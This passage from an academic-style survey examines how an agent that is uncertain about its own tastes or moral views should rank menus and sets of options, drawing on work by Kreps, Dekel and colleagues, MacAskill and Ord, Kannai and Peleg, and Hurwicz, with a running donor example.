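- The ranking shows a preference for flexibility, which was Kreps's first axiom.
- If *A* is better than *B*, then mixing each of them with a third menu *C* in the same proportions leaves *A*'s mixture better (independence).

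The half-and-half mixture of *A* and *C* is the menu of all even gambles between a lottery in *A* and a lottery in *C*. The argument for independence starts with a coin flip that decides whether the agent will choose from *A* or from *C*. An agent that prefers *A* to *B* should prefer this to a flip between *B* and *C*, because replacing *B* with *A* improves the result of heads and leaves tails unchanged. With the mixed menu, the agent instead chooses before the coin lands. This change in order makes no difference if the agent will know its taste when it chooses and that taste obeys expected utility, because it will then pick the gamble that combines the best lottery in *A* with the best in *C*.

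A ranking satisfies the five axioms exactly when the formula at the start of this section can produce it, where each *u* is an expected-utility function (and an integral replaces the sum if the list of tastes is infinite). The 2001 paper also covered agents who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for instance to avoid temptation, but its continuity axiom was too weak for that case. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) added the missing condition in a corrigendum and proved that it isn't needed when larger menus are never worse.

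If the list of tastes is finite, only one list fits the agent's choices. Suppose that two lists fit and that one includes a taste *t* that the other lacks. Start with the menu of all lotteries and, for each taste on either list, cut away every lottery whose utility under that taste is above some level. Expected-utility tastes have straight indifference curves, so we can choose the levels so that every cut forms part of the edge of what remains. Now undo the cut for *t*. The menu grows, but its best utility rises only under *t*, so an agent with the second list would be indifferent to the change. If the agent is indifferent to every such change, then *t* makes no difference to the agent's choices and didn't belong on the first list either.

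An observer can now compare how uncertain two agents are about their tastes. If agent A values an addition to a menu whenever agent B does, then A's list of possible tastes includes every taste on B's. This comparison isn't possible in Kreps's setting, because the same ranking of menus can come from a longer or a shorter list.

The list is unique only if we assume that every future taste obeys expected utility. Without that assumption, other lists fit too, but Dekel and colleagues prove that they are longer, provided that the agent always values a menu more when its best score under any taste rises. The list describes what the agent expects to want when it chooses from the menu, so an observer who studied the donor waiting for advice would recover the two averaged utility functions, not *u1* and *u2*.

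Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, reject independence for agents who expect to be partly ignorant even when they choose. Suppose an agent is indifferent between committing to one lottery and to another, but suspects that details it can't foresee might spoil either. It may prefer a gamble between the two, settled only after the details emerge, because the same details are unlikely to spoil both. Independence rules out this preference. A donor who uses the worst-case rule would have it, since a coin toss between reserves and clinics guarantees an expected score of 5 whichever candidate is right. A donor who averages would not, because the coin toss is then worth only the average of the two grants. This is therefore a good objection to independence as a general requirement of rationality, but it doesn't affect agents who maximise expected value throughout.

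### Likely tastes and strong tastes

Dekel and colleagues' theorem identifies the tastes but not their probabilities. Suppose one donor thinks *u1* and *u2* equally likely and uses the original scores. Another has credence 0.8 in *u1* and 0.2 in *u2*, but her scores are five eighths as large under *u1* and two and a half times as large under *u2*. They value every menu identically. Reserves under *u1*, for example, contribute 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the first donor and 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 for the second. The formula depends only on the product of each candidate's probability and its scale, so we can't tell from choices among menus whether a taste is likely or strong.

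Economists usually infer probabilities from bets. If someone would rather win a dollar on rain than a dollar on sunshine, they conclude that she thinks rain is more likely. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in either weather. A similar assumption fails when she is uncertain about her tastes, because the states differ in how much she values the prizes. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money to solve this problem. A diner may not know what she will want to eat but know how much she will value the money left after the meal, so the value of money provides a common scale for all her possible tastes.

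Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses a public event instead. A retailer signs a supply contract today. Tomorrow she alone will learn whether demand is high or low, but everyone will observe consumer confidence, so the contract can offer her one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. Suppose both levels of confidence are equally likely, and she wants a large delivery only when demand is high. If she likes a slightly better chance of a large delivery on the high-confidence menu exactly as much as an improvement twice as big on the low-confidence menu, she thinks high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. How much she values a large delivery in high demand doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

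Suppose a similar test with small deliveries shows that she thinks low demand is half as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. The only probabilities of high demand that fit both ratios are 2/3 when confidence is high and 1/3 when it is low. With these probabilities, her ranking of contracts also determines the utility scales.

The method fails if confidence carries no information about demand, because both ratios are then 1 and any probability fits. Sadowski proves that the beliefs are unique exactly when the public event produces as many independent sets of conditional beliefs as there are tastes. He must also assume that confidence changes how likely the retailer thinks each taste is but not how strong it will be. Her choices among contracts can't test this assumption, because he proves that any choices that fit a model where confidence changes both also fit one where it changes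 only the beliefs. The probabilities are therefore unique only given the convention that the strength of each taste doesn't depend on confidence, and he acknowledges that they may not be the retailer's real beliefs.

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) adds data on what the agent later picks from the menu. Suppose a diner would mind losing salad from the menu as much as losing steak, and that she orders salad one night in four and steak the other three. If she foresaw these frequencies, then getting salad on a salad night must matter three times as much to her as getting steak on a steak night. We can infer the probability of each kind of night from how often she orders each dish, and then infer the scale of her utility on each kind of night from her choice of restaurant.

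Two conditions link the diner's choice of restaurant with her orders. If adding a dish makes the menu strictly better for her, she must sometimes order it. If she sometimes orders a dish for any reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu strictly better. Ahn and Sarver prove that, if each stage of choice is consistent with expected utility on its own, these conditions hold exactly when one set of tastes and probabilities explains both stages. A diner who meets only the first condition has overlooked a taste she turns out to have. Her orders still show how often she has that taste, but not how much it matters to her, because it didn't affect her choice of restaurant.

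These methods suit tastes that recur or depend on public events. They help less with moral uncertainty, which a person might resolve once or never, so there are no frequencies to observe. She can consult her own credences instead, but she still needs to know how a unit of value on one view compares with a unit on another.

### Putting moral theories on one scale

Multiplying the scores under one candidate can change both which grant the donor should make and how menus rank. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, {*a*} is worth 6, {*b*} is worth 4, {*a*, *s*} is worth 8.4 and {*b*, *s*} is worth 7.6. If we triple every score under *u2*, {*b*} is worth 12, and {*a*, *s*} falls behind {*b*, *s*}, by 13.2 to 15.6.

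Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they average over moral theories. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that a morally uncertain person should choose the option with the highest expected *choiceworthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons in favour of it, if every theory is cardinal and the theories' units are comparable.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who has credence 0.4 in an impartial moral theory and 0.6 in one that favours family. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 and giving it to relatives has 10. On the family theory, the charity has 40 and the relatives 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the winner should give to the charity despite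 thinking the family theory more likely.

Following whichever theory one finds most credible avoids these comparisons, but the resulting choice can depend on how finely one divides the theories. MacAskill and Ord give the example of Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then notices that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, each with credence 0.3. The theory that forbids the killing is now the one she finds most credible, so under this rule she should not kill, although her credence that the killing is permissible is still 0.6.

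Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two theories as one if the person is certain they will never disagree about any choice she faces, but small disagreements are common. MacAskill and Ord describe Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off count for more but splits that credence evenly among 98 versions of the view, because she doesn't know how much more. The versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Tracy's favourite theory is then utilitarianism, at 2%, and the rule requires her to follow it even when its recommendation is wrong on all 98 versions. This is a strong reason to add up support across theories, but adding requires a common scale, which the example doesn't provide.

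Sometimes the theories overlap enough to provide a common unit. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor named Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving it all to Anne produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving it all to Charlotte produces 100 for Charlotte, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. If a unit of human welfare is worth the same on both views, splitting the drug has an expected value of 73.5, while giving it all to either patient has an expected value of 50. Anne's welfare provides the common unit here, as money did in the diner's case.

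Makins argues that many pairs of theories have no such common element. Choiceworthiness may mean different things in different theories, and no third theory converts one meaning into the other. Even theories with the same concept of choiceworthiness don't come with matching units. Some moral codes include no numbers at all. For example, nothing in the Ten Commandments specifies how much worse it is to break one than another.

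One response is to *normalise* the scores, which means choosing their units by a rule. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same highest and lowest scores in each situation. When theories can't otherwise be compared, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord instead favour giving them the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Either rule would undo the tripling of *u2*, because multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change its normalised scores.

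But normalised scores depend on which options we include. Suppose we add a fourth option to the donor's table, draining a wetland, which scores −90 under *u1* and 0 under *u2*. The donor would never choose it, but the *u1* scores now span 100 points and the *u2* scores only 10, so equalising the ranges shrinks the *u1* scores tenfold relative to the *u2* scores. The expected values become 0.60 for reserves, 0.94 for clinics and about 0.82 for the mixed programme, which moves clinics from last of the three to first. Equalising the variances also puts clinics first. The problem is worse for menus, because a menu with one option has no spread to equalise. An agent comparing menus has to fix its scales beforehand over some wider set of options, and its ranking may depend on which set it uses.

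Normalising can also erase real differences in what is at stake. Once Makins's lottery winner normalises, each theory assigns 1 to giving to its preferred recipient and 0 to giving to the other, so giving to the relatives scores 0.6 and the alternative scores 0.4. With two options, equalising the ranges always favours the option backed by more total credence, however much is at stake on the other side.

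Without normalisation, however, a theory with high stakes can *swamp* the others and determine the choice even at low credence. With Makins's original numbers, the lottery winner should give to the charity unless their credence in the impartial theory is below about 2%. A theory with larger numbers could prevail at a far lower credence. Makins's remedy is to have the agent ask how much she would desire each option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires, which also balance morality against her other interests. This is a plausible account of what is rational for her given what she cares about. It is less satisfying if she wants to know how much she ought to care, because someone who would be only mildly bothered to learn that eating meat is gravely wrong would give that possibility little weight.

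### Choosing which options to permit

Averaging can also be very demanding. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, describe Sue, who has received $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may spend it as she likes, but she gives 1% credence to Peter Singer's view that she must give it all to the poor. She thinks keeping it would be only a minor wrong even if Singer is right. If she must minimise expected wrongness, she has to give everything away, since only that is certainly permissible. Barry and Tomlin find this implausible and think she should give some of it away and be free to do as she likes with the rest.

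They propose comparing *option sets*. An option set is a set of acts that the agent might treat as permissible. It differs from the menus discussed so far because all the acts are already available to her, and the question is which ones she may choose from. A moral theory can evaluate this set as a whole. Under the theory that permits Sue to keep her money, she may also give it away, but requiring her to do so is objectionable.

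In Barry and Tomlin's worked example there are three acts, A, B and C. Theory 1, with credence 0.4, permits only A, and scores B at −1 and C at −20 for wrongness. Theory 2, with credence 0.6, permits all three but values having a range of permitted acts. It scores the set (A) at −10 for being too restrictive, (AB) at −2 and (ABC) at 0. Each theory's score for a set is the average wrongness of its members plus any score for the set itself:

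| Option set | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| (AB) | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| (ABC) | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The set (AB) beats the other two, so the agent may do B, although only A is certainly permissible.

Barry and Tomlin use the average because the agent may pick any act in the set, and they treat all those acts as equally choiceworthy. The formula for menus uses the best member instead, on the assumption that the agent will learn which candidate is right and pick accordingly. So adding C lowers the set's score on Theory 1, whereas adding an option never lowers a menu's value. The average also depends on how finely we divide the acts. If we split C into two nearly identical acts, each scored at −20, Theory 1's score for permitting everything falls from −7 to −10.25.

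Barry and Tomlin acknowledge that their method needs even more comparisons than expected choiceworthiness does. The agent must compare the wrongness of acts across theories, compare the scores for whole sets across theories, and ideally weigh one kind of score against the other. Ties are also a problem, because two sets, (DE) and (DF), might share the top score while (DEF) scores lower. An agent told to use either winning set can then choose any of the three acts, just as (DEF) would have allowed. Barry and Tomlin suggest that she pick one winning set and stick to it, but concede that in practice this is nearly the same as letting her choose from (DEF).

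Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, also object that the dominant views are too demanding, and add that these views leave no room for supererogation, meaning good acts that go beyond duty. They propose that more than one set of preferences can be permissible, and that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to at least one permissible set. Morally permissible preferences yield morally permissible options, and the same holds for rational permissibility. They intend the view to also cover agents who give credence to indeterminate theories.

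This idea can help the donor, who may have no way to settle how many units of *u1* a unit of *u2* is worth. If that number is *k* and the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, reserves are worth 6, clinics 4*k* and the mixed programme 3.6 + 2.4*k*. Reserves are best if *k* is below 1, the mixed programme if *k* is between 1 and 2.25, and clinics if *k* is higher. If the donor may permissibly use any rate from a half to three, all three grants are permissible today. But if the donor will learn which candidate is right, keeping reserves and clinics open is worth 6 + 4*k*, which is more than the mixed programme at every positive rate.

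## Judging sets of options by their worst and best cases

Averaging over candidate utility functions requires a probability for each, and an agent may have no basis for choosing those probabilities. A donor might be able to score every grant both on the view that nature matters more and on the view that health does, but have no idea how likely either view is to be right. The donor can still judge a menu of grants by its value under the least favourable view, or under the most favourable one.

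As before, a menu's worst case depends on timing. After learning, it is the lowest of the menu's best scores under the various candidates. Before learning, it is the highest of its options' lowest scores. The best case is the highest score that any option on the menu gets under any candidate, so timing makes no difference to it. With the donor's original scores, which are 10 and 0 for reserves (*a*), 0 and 10 for clinics (*b*), and 6 and 6 for the mixed programme (*s*), the values are:

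| Menu | Worst case after learning | Worst case before learning | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| {*b*} | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| {*s*} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| {*a*, *s*} | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| {*b*, *s*} | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| {*a*, *b*, *s*} | 10 | 6 | 10 |

### Which of these rules reward flexibility

Under the best-case rule, the merged menu *A* ∪ *B* is worth exactly as much as the better of *A* and *B*, because its highest score was already on one of them. An optimistic donor who can already fund reserves would pay nothing to keep the option of funding clinics, because {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} are both worth 10.

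The worst-case rule before learning has the same property. Both rules give each option a score that doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. The optimist uses the option's highest score (10, 10 and 6 for *a*, *b* and *s*), and the pessimist uses its lowest (0, 0 and 6). A menu is then worth the score of its best option, as it is for Alice, who is sure of her ranking.

Tyson's *Rationalizability of menu preferences* gives a test for whether choices among menus could come from a single ranking of options, even when an observer has seen only some of the menus. If a menu is strictly better than every menu in a collection, it must also be strictly better than any menu whose options all appear somewhere in that collection. The worst-case rule after learning fails this test because it ranks {*s*}, worth 6, above {*a*} and {*b*}, each worth 0, but below {*a*, *b*}, worth 10.

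So a pessimist who expects to learn does value flexibility. Adding an option to a menu never lowers any candidate's best score, so it never makes the menu worse, as Kreps's first axiom requires. But the pessimist violates his second axiom, under which an option that adds nothing to a menu also adds nothing to any larger menu that includes the first. Suppose the donor could also return the money, an option *z* that scores 0 under both candidates. Adding reserves to {*z*} gains nothing, since the donor would still get 0 if health matters more. But adding reserves to {*z*, *b*} raises its value from 0 to 10.

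This happens because a minimum rises only when the lowest score does, whereas Kreps's combining function has to rise whenever any score does. The menu {*z*} scores badly under both candidates. Adding reserves raises the score under *u1*, but the minimum doesn't rise until another option raises the score under *u2*. The same thing happens without *z*. Adding reserves to {*s*} doesn't raise its value, while adding them to {*b*, *s*} raises its value from 6 to 10.

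A donor who follows this rule therefore shouldn't assess options one at a time. Adding only reserves to {*z*} gains nothing, and neither does adding only clinics, but adding both gains 10. A donor who dropped every option that added nothing by itself would miss that gain. One repair is to break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. A menu then becomes better whenever its best score under any candidate improves, and both of Kreps's axioms hold.

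How much a pessimist values flexibility also depends on how the candidates' levels compare. If we add 20 to every score under *u2*, which leaves the preferences under each candidate unchanged, {*a*} is worth 10 and {*a*, *b*} is still worth only 10. The worst case now always occurs under *u1*, so the donor ranks menus by *u1* alone and would give up nothing to keep clinics open. A donor who can't defend any comparison of levels can't justify using the rule, although minimax regret, which compares only shortfalls, may still be available.

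### Why the worst-case rule needs fixed candidates

Since the worst-case rule can break Kreps's second axiom and averaging can't, it might seem that choices among menus would show whether an agent is a pessimist. But an agent that satisfies both axioms might also be one. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, proved that every ranking of menus with a preference for flexibility is also the ranking of some worst-case agent that chooses after learning. Take any function *V* that assigns a number to each menu and never falls when a menu gains an option. Then there is a list of utility functions for which

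*V*(*A*) = the minimum over *u* in the list of the maximum over *x* in *A* of *u*(*x*)

for every menu *A*.

With finitely many options the proof is short. Let *X* be the menu of all options. For each menu *B*, create one state, with a utility function that gives *V*(*B*) to every option in *B* and *V*(*X*) to every other option. Since *X* contains every menu, *V*(*X*) is the highest value there is. Now take any menu *A* and look at its best score in the state built from *B*:

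- If *A* has an option outside *B*, its best score is *V*(*X*), which is at least *V*(*A*).
- If all of *A* lies inside *B*, its best score is *V*(*B*), which is also at least *V*(*A*), because *B* contains *A*.

So *A* scores at least *V*(*A*) in every state. Its worst-case score is exactly *V*(*A*), because it gets that score in the state built from *A*.

We can apply this to the donor who averages with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. That donor values {*a*}, {*b*} and {*s*} at 6, 4 and 6, {*a*, *s*} at 8.4, {*b*, *s*} at 7.6, and the other two menus at 10. The states built from those last two menus give every option 10, so we can drop them. The other five are:

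| Option | From {*a*} | From {*b*} | From {*s*} | From {*a*, *s*} | From {*b*, *s*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 10 |
| *b* | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.6 |
| *s* | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The menu {*a*, *s*} scores 8.4 in the fourth state and 10 in all the others, so its worst case is 8.4, as it should be. Someone who saw only the donor's choices among menus could conclude that the donor was an extreme pessimist with five possible sets of tastes, when the donor is actually an averager with two.

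So without limits on the list of utility functions, the worst-case rule implies nothing about menus beyond a preference for flexibility. *Closure operators* (2022) has a similar result that doesn't assume a preference for flexibility. Any ordering of the menus can be represented with subjective states, and with three options the representation needs at most 14 of them. The agent's later choices from the menu can help distinguish the explanations. Gorno and Natenzon show that their pessimist's later choices differ from those in a rival model by Ergin, where it takes effort for the agent to think about its tastes.

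The rule does restrict how menus can be ranked once the candidates are fixed. If *u1* and *u2* are the only candidates, a worst-case donor must be indifferent between {*s*}, {*a*, *s*} and {*b*, *s*}, which all have a worst case of 6. The averager isn't indifferent between them, so can't be following the worst-case rule with those two candidates. An agent deciding how to choose already has its candidates, and for this agent the theorem mainly shows the danger of adding more freely. With suitable extra candidates, the agent could justify any ranking of menus that never penalises a longer menu.

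The theorem doesn't cover agents who sometimes prefer a shorter menu. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) studies such agents by replacing the preference-for-flexibility axiom with a weaker one, which identifies the kind of flexibility they do value. In its representation, some subjective states can have negative weight, so a better score in one of those states makes the menu worse.

### Sets from which chance picks

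So far the agent has chosen the option from the menu. The survey by Barberà and colleagues distinguishes this case from one where chance determines the option. If *x* is better than *y* and either might result, {*x*, *y*} is worse than {*x*} and better than {*y*}, whatever the probabilities.

An option of unknown value can be treated as the set of values it might have. Reserves will turn out to be worth 10 or 0, and the donor can't choose which. A donor without credences might describe reserves by the set {10, 0} and the mixed programme by {6}, then look for a reasonable way to rank such sets. Economists say that an agent faces *complete uncertainty* when they know which outcomes are possible but can't assign them probabilities.

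Two axioms look reasonable here. They assume that no two outcomes are equally good.

- *Dominance*: adding an outcome that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- *Independence*: if *A* is strictly better than *B*, then adding the same new outcome to both doesn't make *B* strictly better than *A*.

If the agent picks from the set, only the first half of dominance holds, because adding a bad option to a menu does no harm. For sets from which chance picks, Barberà, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984) proved in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives* that two axioms of this type imply that every set is exactly as good as the set containing only its best and worst members.

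Three outcomes, 10, 5 and 0, are enough to show why. By dominance, {10} is better than {10, 5}. Adding 0 to both sets can't reverse this, so {10, 0} is at least as good as {10, 5, 0}. By dominance again, {5, 0} is better than {0}. Adding 10 to both sets can't reverse this either, so {10, 5, 0} is at least as good as {10, 0}. These two sets are therefore equally good, and the middle outcome makes no difference, whether it is 5, 9 or 1. The same argument works for larger sets, with all the middle outcomes in place of the 5.

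### The Kannai–Peleg impossibility

Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that if there are at least six outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of all the sets satisfies both dominance and independence. The proof, which Barberà and colleagues give in full, needs only a few comparisons. With the outcomes numbered from 6 (the best) to 1 (the worst), it starts with how {4} compares with {5, 2}.

Suppose {4} is better than {5, 2}. Adding 1 to both makes {4, 1} at least as good as {5, 2, 1}. Since only the best and worst members matter, we can fill in the middle of each set, which makes {4, 3, 2, 1} at least as good as {5, 4, 3, 2, 1}. But by dominance the second set is better, because it adds 5, which is better than every member of the first set.

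So {5, 2} must be at least as good as {4}, and therefore better than {3}. Adding 6 to both makes {6, 5, 2} at least as good as {6, 3}. Adding the intermediate options to each set again makes {6, 5, 4, 3, 2} at least as good as {6, 5, 4, 3}. But dominance makes the first set worse, because it adds only a 2, which is worse than everything in the second set, so both answers lead to a contradiction.

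Kannai and Peleg credit Peter Fishburn with the following explanation. Dominance excludes rules that rank sets by their total goodness, since adding a 1 to {4} raises the total but should make the set worse. Independence excludes rules that rank sets by their average goodness, since adding the same option to two sets can reverse their order. For example, {4} averages 4 and {5, 2} averages 3.5, but after we add a 1 to both, the averages are 2.5 and about 2.67.

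*Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results* (Maly, 2022) describes how little the theorem's conditions must be relaxed to avoid the impossibility. With five outcomes, a complete ranking can satisfy both axioms. With six, a ranking can satisfy both if it leaves one suitable set unranked, such as the set of the two worst outcomes. An agent with incomplete preferences can satisfy both axioms for any number of outcomes by ranking *A* at least as high as *B* exactly when *A*'s best and worst members are at least as good as *B*'s, respectively. Every transitive ranking of all the sets that satisfies both axioms agrees with these comparisons. If independence also had to preserve strict preferences, even an incomplete ranking would be impossible with three outcomes, because the two steps in the three-outcome argument would make {10, 0} both better and worse than {10,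 5, 0}.

For an agent that is unsure of its utility function, the trouble comes mostly from describing options by sets of scores. A set doesn't record which candidate gives which score, as Barberà and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two candidates score one option (4, 4) and another (5, 2). With equal weights, the averages are 4 and 3.5. Adding a third candidate that gives both options a 1 lowers the averages to 3 and about 2.67. The first option still ranks higher because the new score has the same weight for both. In the version with sets, the 1 made up half of {4, 1} but only a third of {5, 2, 1}. An agent that keeps the whole table and averages can therefore satisfy the natural counterparts of both axioms. But it needs weights for the candidates, so it faces the same problem that led the donor to use worst and best cases.

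### Weighing the worst case against the best

Someone can keep the whole table, refuse to weight the candidates, and still end up looking only at extremes. Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, showed this in 1951 for agents who can't assign probabilities to the states of the world. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version of the argument, which Arrow and Hurwicz later tidied up in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. With candidate utility functions in place of states, its conditions are:

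- The ranking is transitive, and every option is as good as itself.
- An option that scores at least as high under every candidate is at least as good, and one that scores strictly higher under every candidate is strictly better.
- It doesn't matter which candidate gives which score.
- If two candidates agree with each other about both options, it doesn't matter whether we count them as one candidate or two.

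With three candidates, one option might score (0, 0, 10) and another (10, 10, 0). The first two candidates agree about both options, so we can merge them, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). By the third condition, these are equally good. The same condition lets us reorder (10, 10, 0) as (0, 10, 10), so (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. Any option that scores 0, 10 and something in between lies between these two, so it is as good as both.

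This is hard to accept, because (0, 10, 10) is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) under every candidate and much better under the second. If we also require that such an option be ranked strictly better, the conditions contradict each other. Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, relied on this requirement when she ordered the risotto because one moral view favoured it and the other was neutral. Under Hurwicz's conditions, she would lose that reason if adding two more views gave both dishes the same best and worst scores. The third condition seems to be the one to give up, since few people are so ignorant that they would treat every moral view they can think of alike. A donor who finds *u1* even slightly more credible than *u2* has a reason to reject it.

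Hurwicz's best-known rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. It becomes the worst-case rule at α = 1 and the best-case rule at α = 0. Before learning, reserves are worth 10(1 − α) and the mixed programme is worth 6, so the donor prefers reserves if α is below 0.4.

When the donor chooses after learning, we can apply the same weights to a menu's worst and best cases. Adding clinics to {*a*} raises the worst case from 0 to 10 and leaves the best case at 10, so the addition is worth 10α. Adding reserves to {*s*} leaves the worst case at 6 and raises the best case from 6 to 10, so it is worth 4(1 − α). A more pessimistic donor therefore values the first addition more and the second less. Pessimism can raise or lower the value of flexibility, depending on whether the added option improves the worst case or the best case.

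With two candidates and α strictly between 0 and 1, this rule also satisfies Kreps's second axiom, because a higher score under either candidate always makes the menu better. With three candidates, the rule can violate the axiom again. If a menu's best scores are 0, 5 and 10, raising the 5 to 7 doesn't improve the menu, but it does once another option has raised the 0 to 6, because 5 is then the lowest score.

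Economists still use the formula when they have a set of possible probability distributions but no way to weight them. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) applies it to a central planner because it takes the set directly as input, while rival models also require a prior over the set or a penalty for each distribution in it.

Another way to combine the two cases is to compare worst cases first and use best cases only to break ties. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) proposes this rule for players who don't know what type of opponent they face, and derives it as the finest refinement of the worst-case rule that satisfies three properties. By this rule, {*z*, *a*} beats {*z*}, since both have a worst case of 0 but the first has a best case of 10. But when chance picks from the set, breaking ties this way violates independence. {3} beats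 {4, 2} on its worst member, but after we add a 1 to both, the worst members tie and {4, 2, 1} beats {3, 1} on its best. The mirror-image rule, which compares best members first, also violates independence. Barberà and colleagues missed this in their survey, and Maly credits Arlegi with the correction.

### Requiring a win on both cases

A donor may not know how much weight to give the worst case. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen propose a way to compare options without choosing a weight. Under a *hope-and-prepare* preference, one option is at least as good as another exactly when its worst case and its best case are both at least as good. Their example is a basketball scout who compares young players by "floor" and "ceiling". These preferences are incomplete because if one player has a higher ceiling but a lower floor than another, neither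 is better and they are not equally good.

For the donor's menus after learning, the rule ranks {*a*, *s*}, which has a worst case of 6 and a best case of 10, above both {*a*} and {*s*}. It doesn't rank {*a*} and {*s*} against each other. Like the worst-case rule, it never ranks a menu below one of its subsets, because adding options can't lower the worst case or the best case.

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) studies a much more demanding comparison, the *twofold* preference, which ranks one option above another only if its worst case beats the other's best case. The rule suits someone who will abandon the status quo only for a compelling reason, such as a doctor deciding whether to replace an established treatment. {*a*, *b*} passes this test against {*s*}, because its worst case is 10 and the best case of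 {*s*} is 6. But {*a*, *s*} doesn't pass it against {*a*}, because its worst case is 6 and the best case of {*a*} is 10. A donor who uses this rule therefore can't say that adding the mixed programme to {*a*} is an improvement, although it raises the score under *u2* from 0 to 6 and leaves it unchanged under *u1*.

Echenique and colleagues intend this result, because they are describing people who know the range of outcomes an option might have but can't tell which outcome goes with which state. In a second-price auction, for instance, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding exactly what the object is worth to you is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. People often bid something else. A bidder who compares the worst outcome of an honest bid with the best outcome of a higher one won't see why the higher bid is a mistake. Echenique and colleagues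 prove that a twofold preference respects improvements that hold state by state only if it reduces to ordinary expected utility. Twofold preferences are therefore a plausible description of confused bidders, but a poor guide for a donor who has the whole table and can compare the columns one by one.

Hope-and-prepare preferences have the opposite weakness, since they can rank options that the candidates strongly disagree about. Suppose a grant for reserves with a small first-aid post scores 10 under *u1* and 1 under *u2*, while a grant for clinics scores 0 under *u1* and 10 under *u2*. The best cases tie at 10 and the reserves have the better worst case, 1 rather than 0, so under these preferences the donor should fund the reserves. But a donor who is nearly sure that health matters more would find this absurd, because the clinics are then better by 10 to 1.

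The original theory applies the rule to sets of probability distributions over the states, rather than to single states. If the donor's credence in *u1* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected value of the reserves with the first-aid post ranges from 3.7 to 5.5, and that of clinics from 5 to 7. Clinics are now better in both the worst and the best case. But the donor must rule out some credences to get this answer, so complete ignorance is no longer the reason for using the rule.

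Bardier and colleagues prove that if the three rules use the same set of probability distributions, twofold preferences make the fewest comparisons and hope-and-prepare preferences the most. A rule that requires every distribution in the set to agree falls in between. They also show that if a complete ranking agrees with the hope-and-prepare comparisons and meets three standard conditions, including continuity, it must be a Hurwicz average with the same α for every option. A donor who accepts those comparisons and conditions but has to rank every pair therefore only needs to choose α.

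### From unknown probabilities to unknown values

Hurwicz's rule and the two related incomplete rules were developed for a different problem, in which the agent knows how good each outcome is but not how likely it is. The formulas can easily be applied to candidate utility functions, but the arguments for them don't carry over because they assume the agent already knows the value of each outcome.

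Both axiom systems compare options with sure outcomes. Echenique and colleagues assume that if an agent can't rank either of two options against the same sure outcome, it can't rank the options against each other. Bardier and colleagues use a more permissive axiom. Suppose option A ranges from 4 to 9 and option B from 1 to 5. The agent can't rank A against a sure 6 but prefers the 6 to B. It can't rank B against a sure 3 but prefers A to the 3. Under Bardier and colleagues' axiom, these two sets of comparisons are enough to rank A above B.

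In their setting, a sure sum of money is a natural yardstick, because the agent is unsure only about which state will occur. But a guarantee that the reserves will go ahead leaves the donor just as unsure how good that would be. To use these axioms, the donor needs something that is equally good under every candidate. The mixed programme in the table meets this condition, but only because we stipulated that both of its 6s represent the same amount of value. Money left over after a meal might serve as a yardstick for a diner who is unsure of her tastes. If Makins is right that many pairs of moral theories share no common element, a morally uncertain agent will often have no yardstick.

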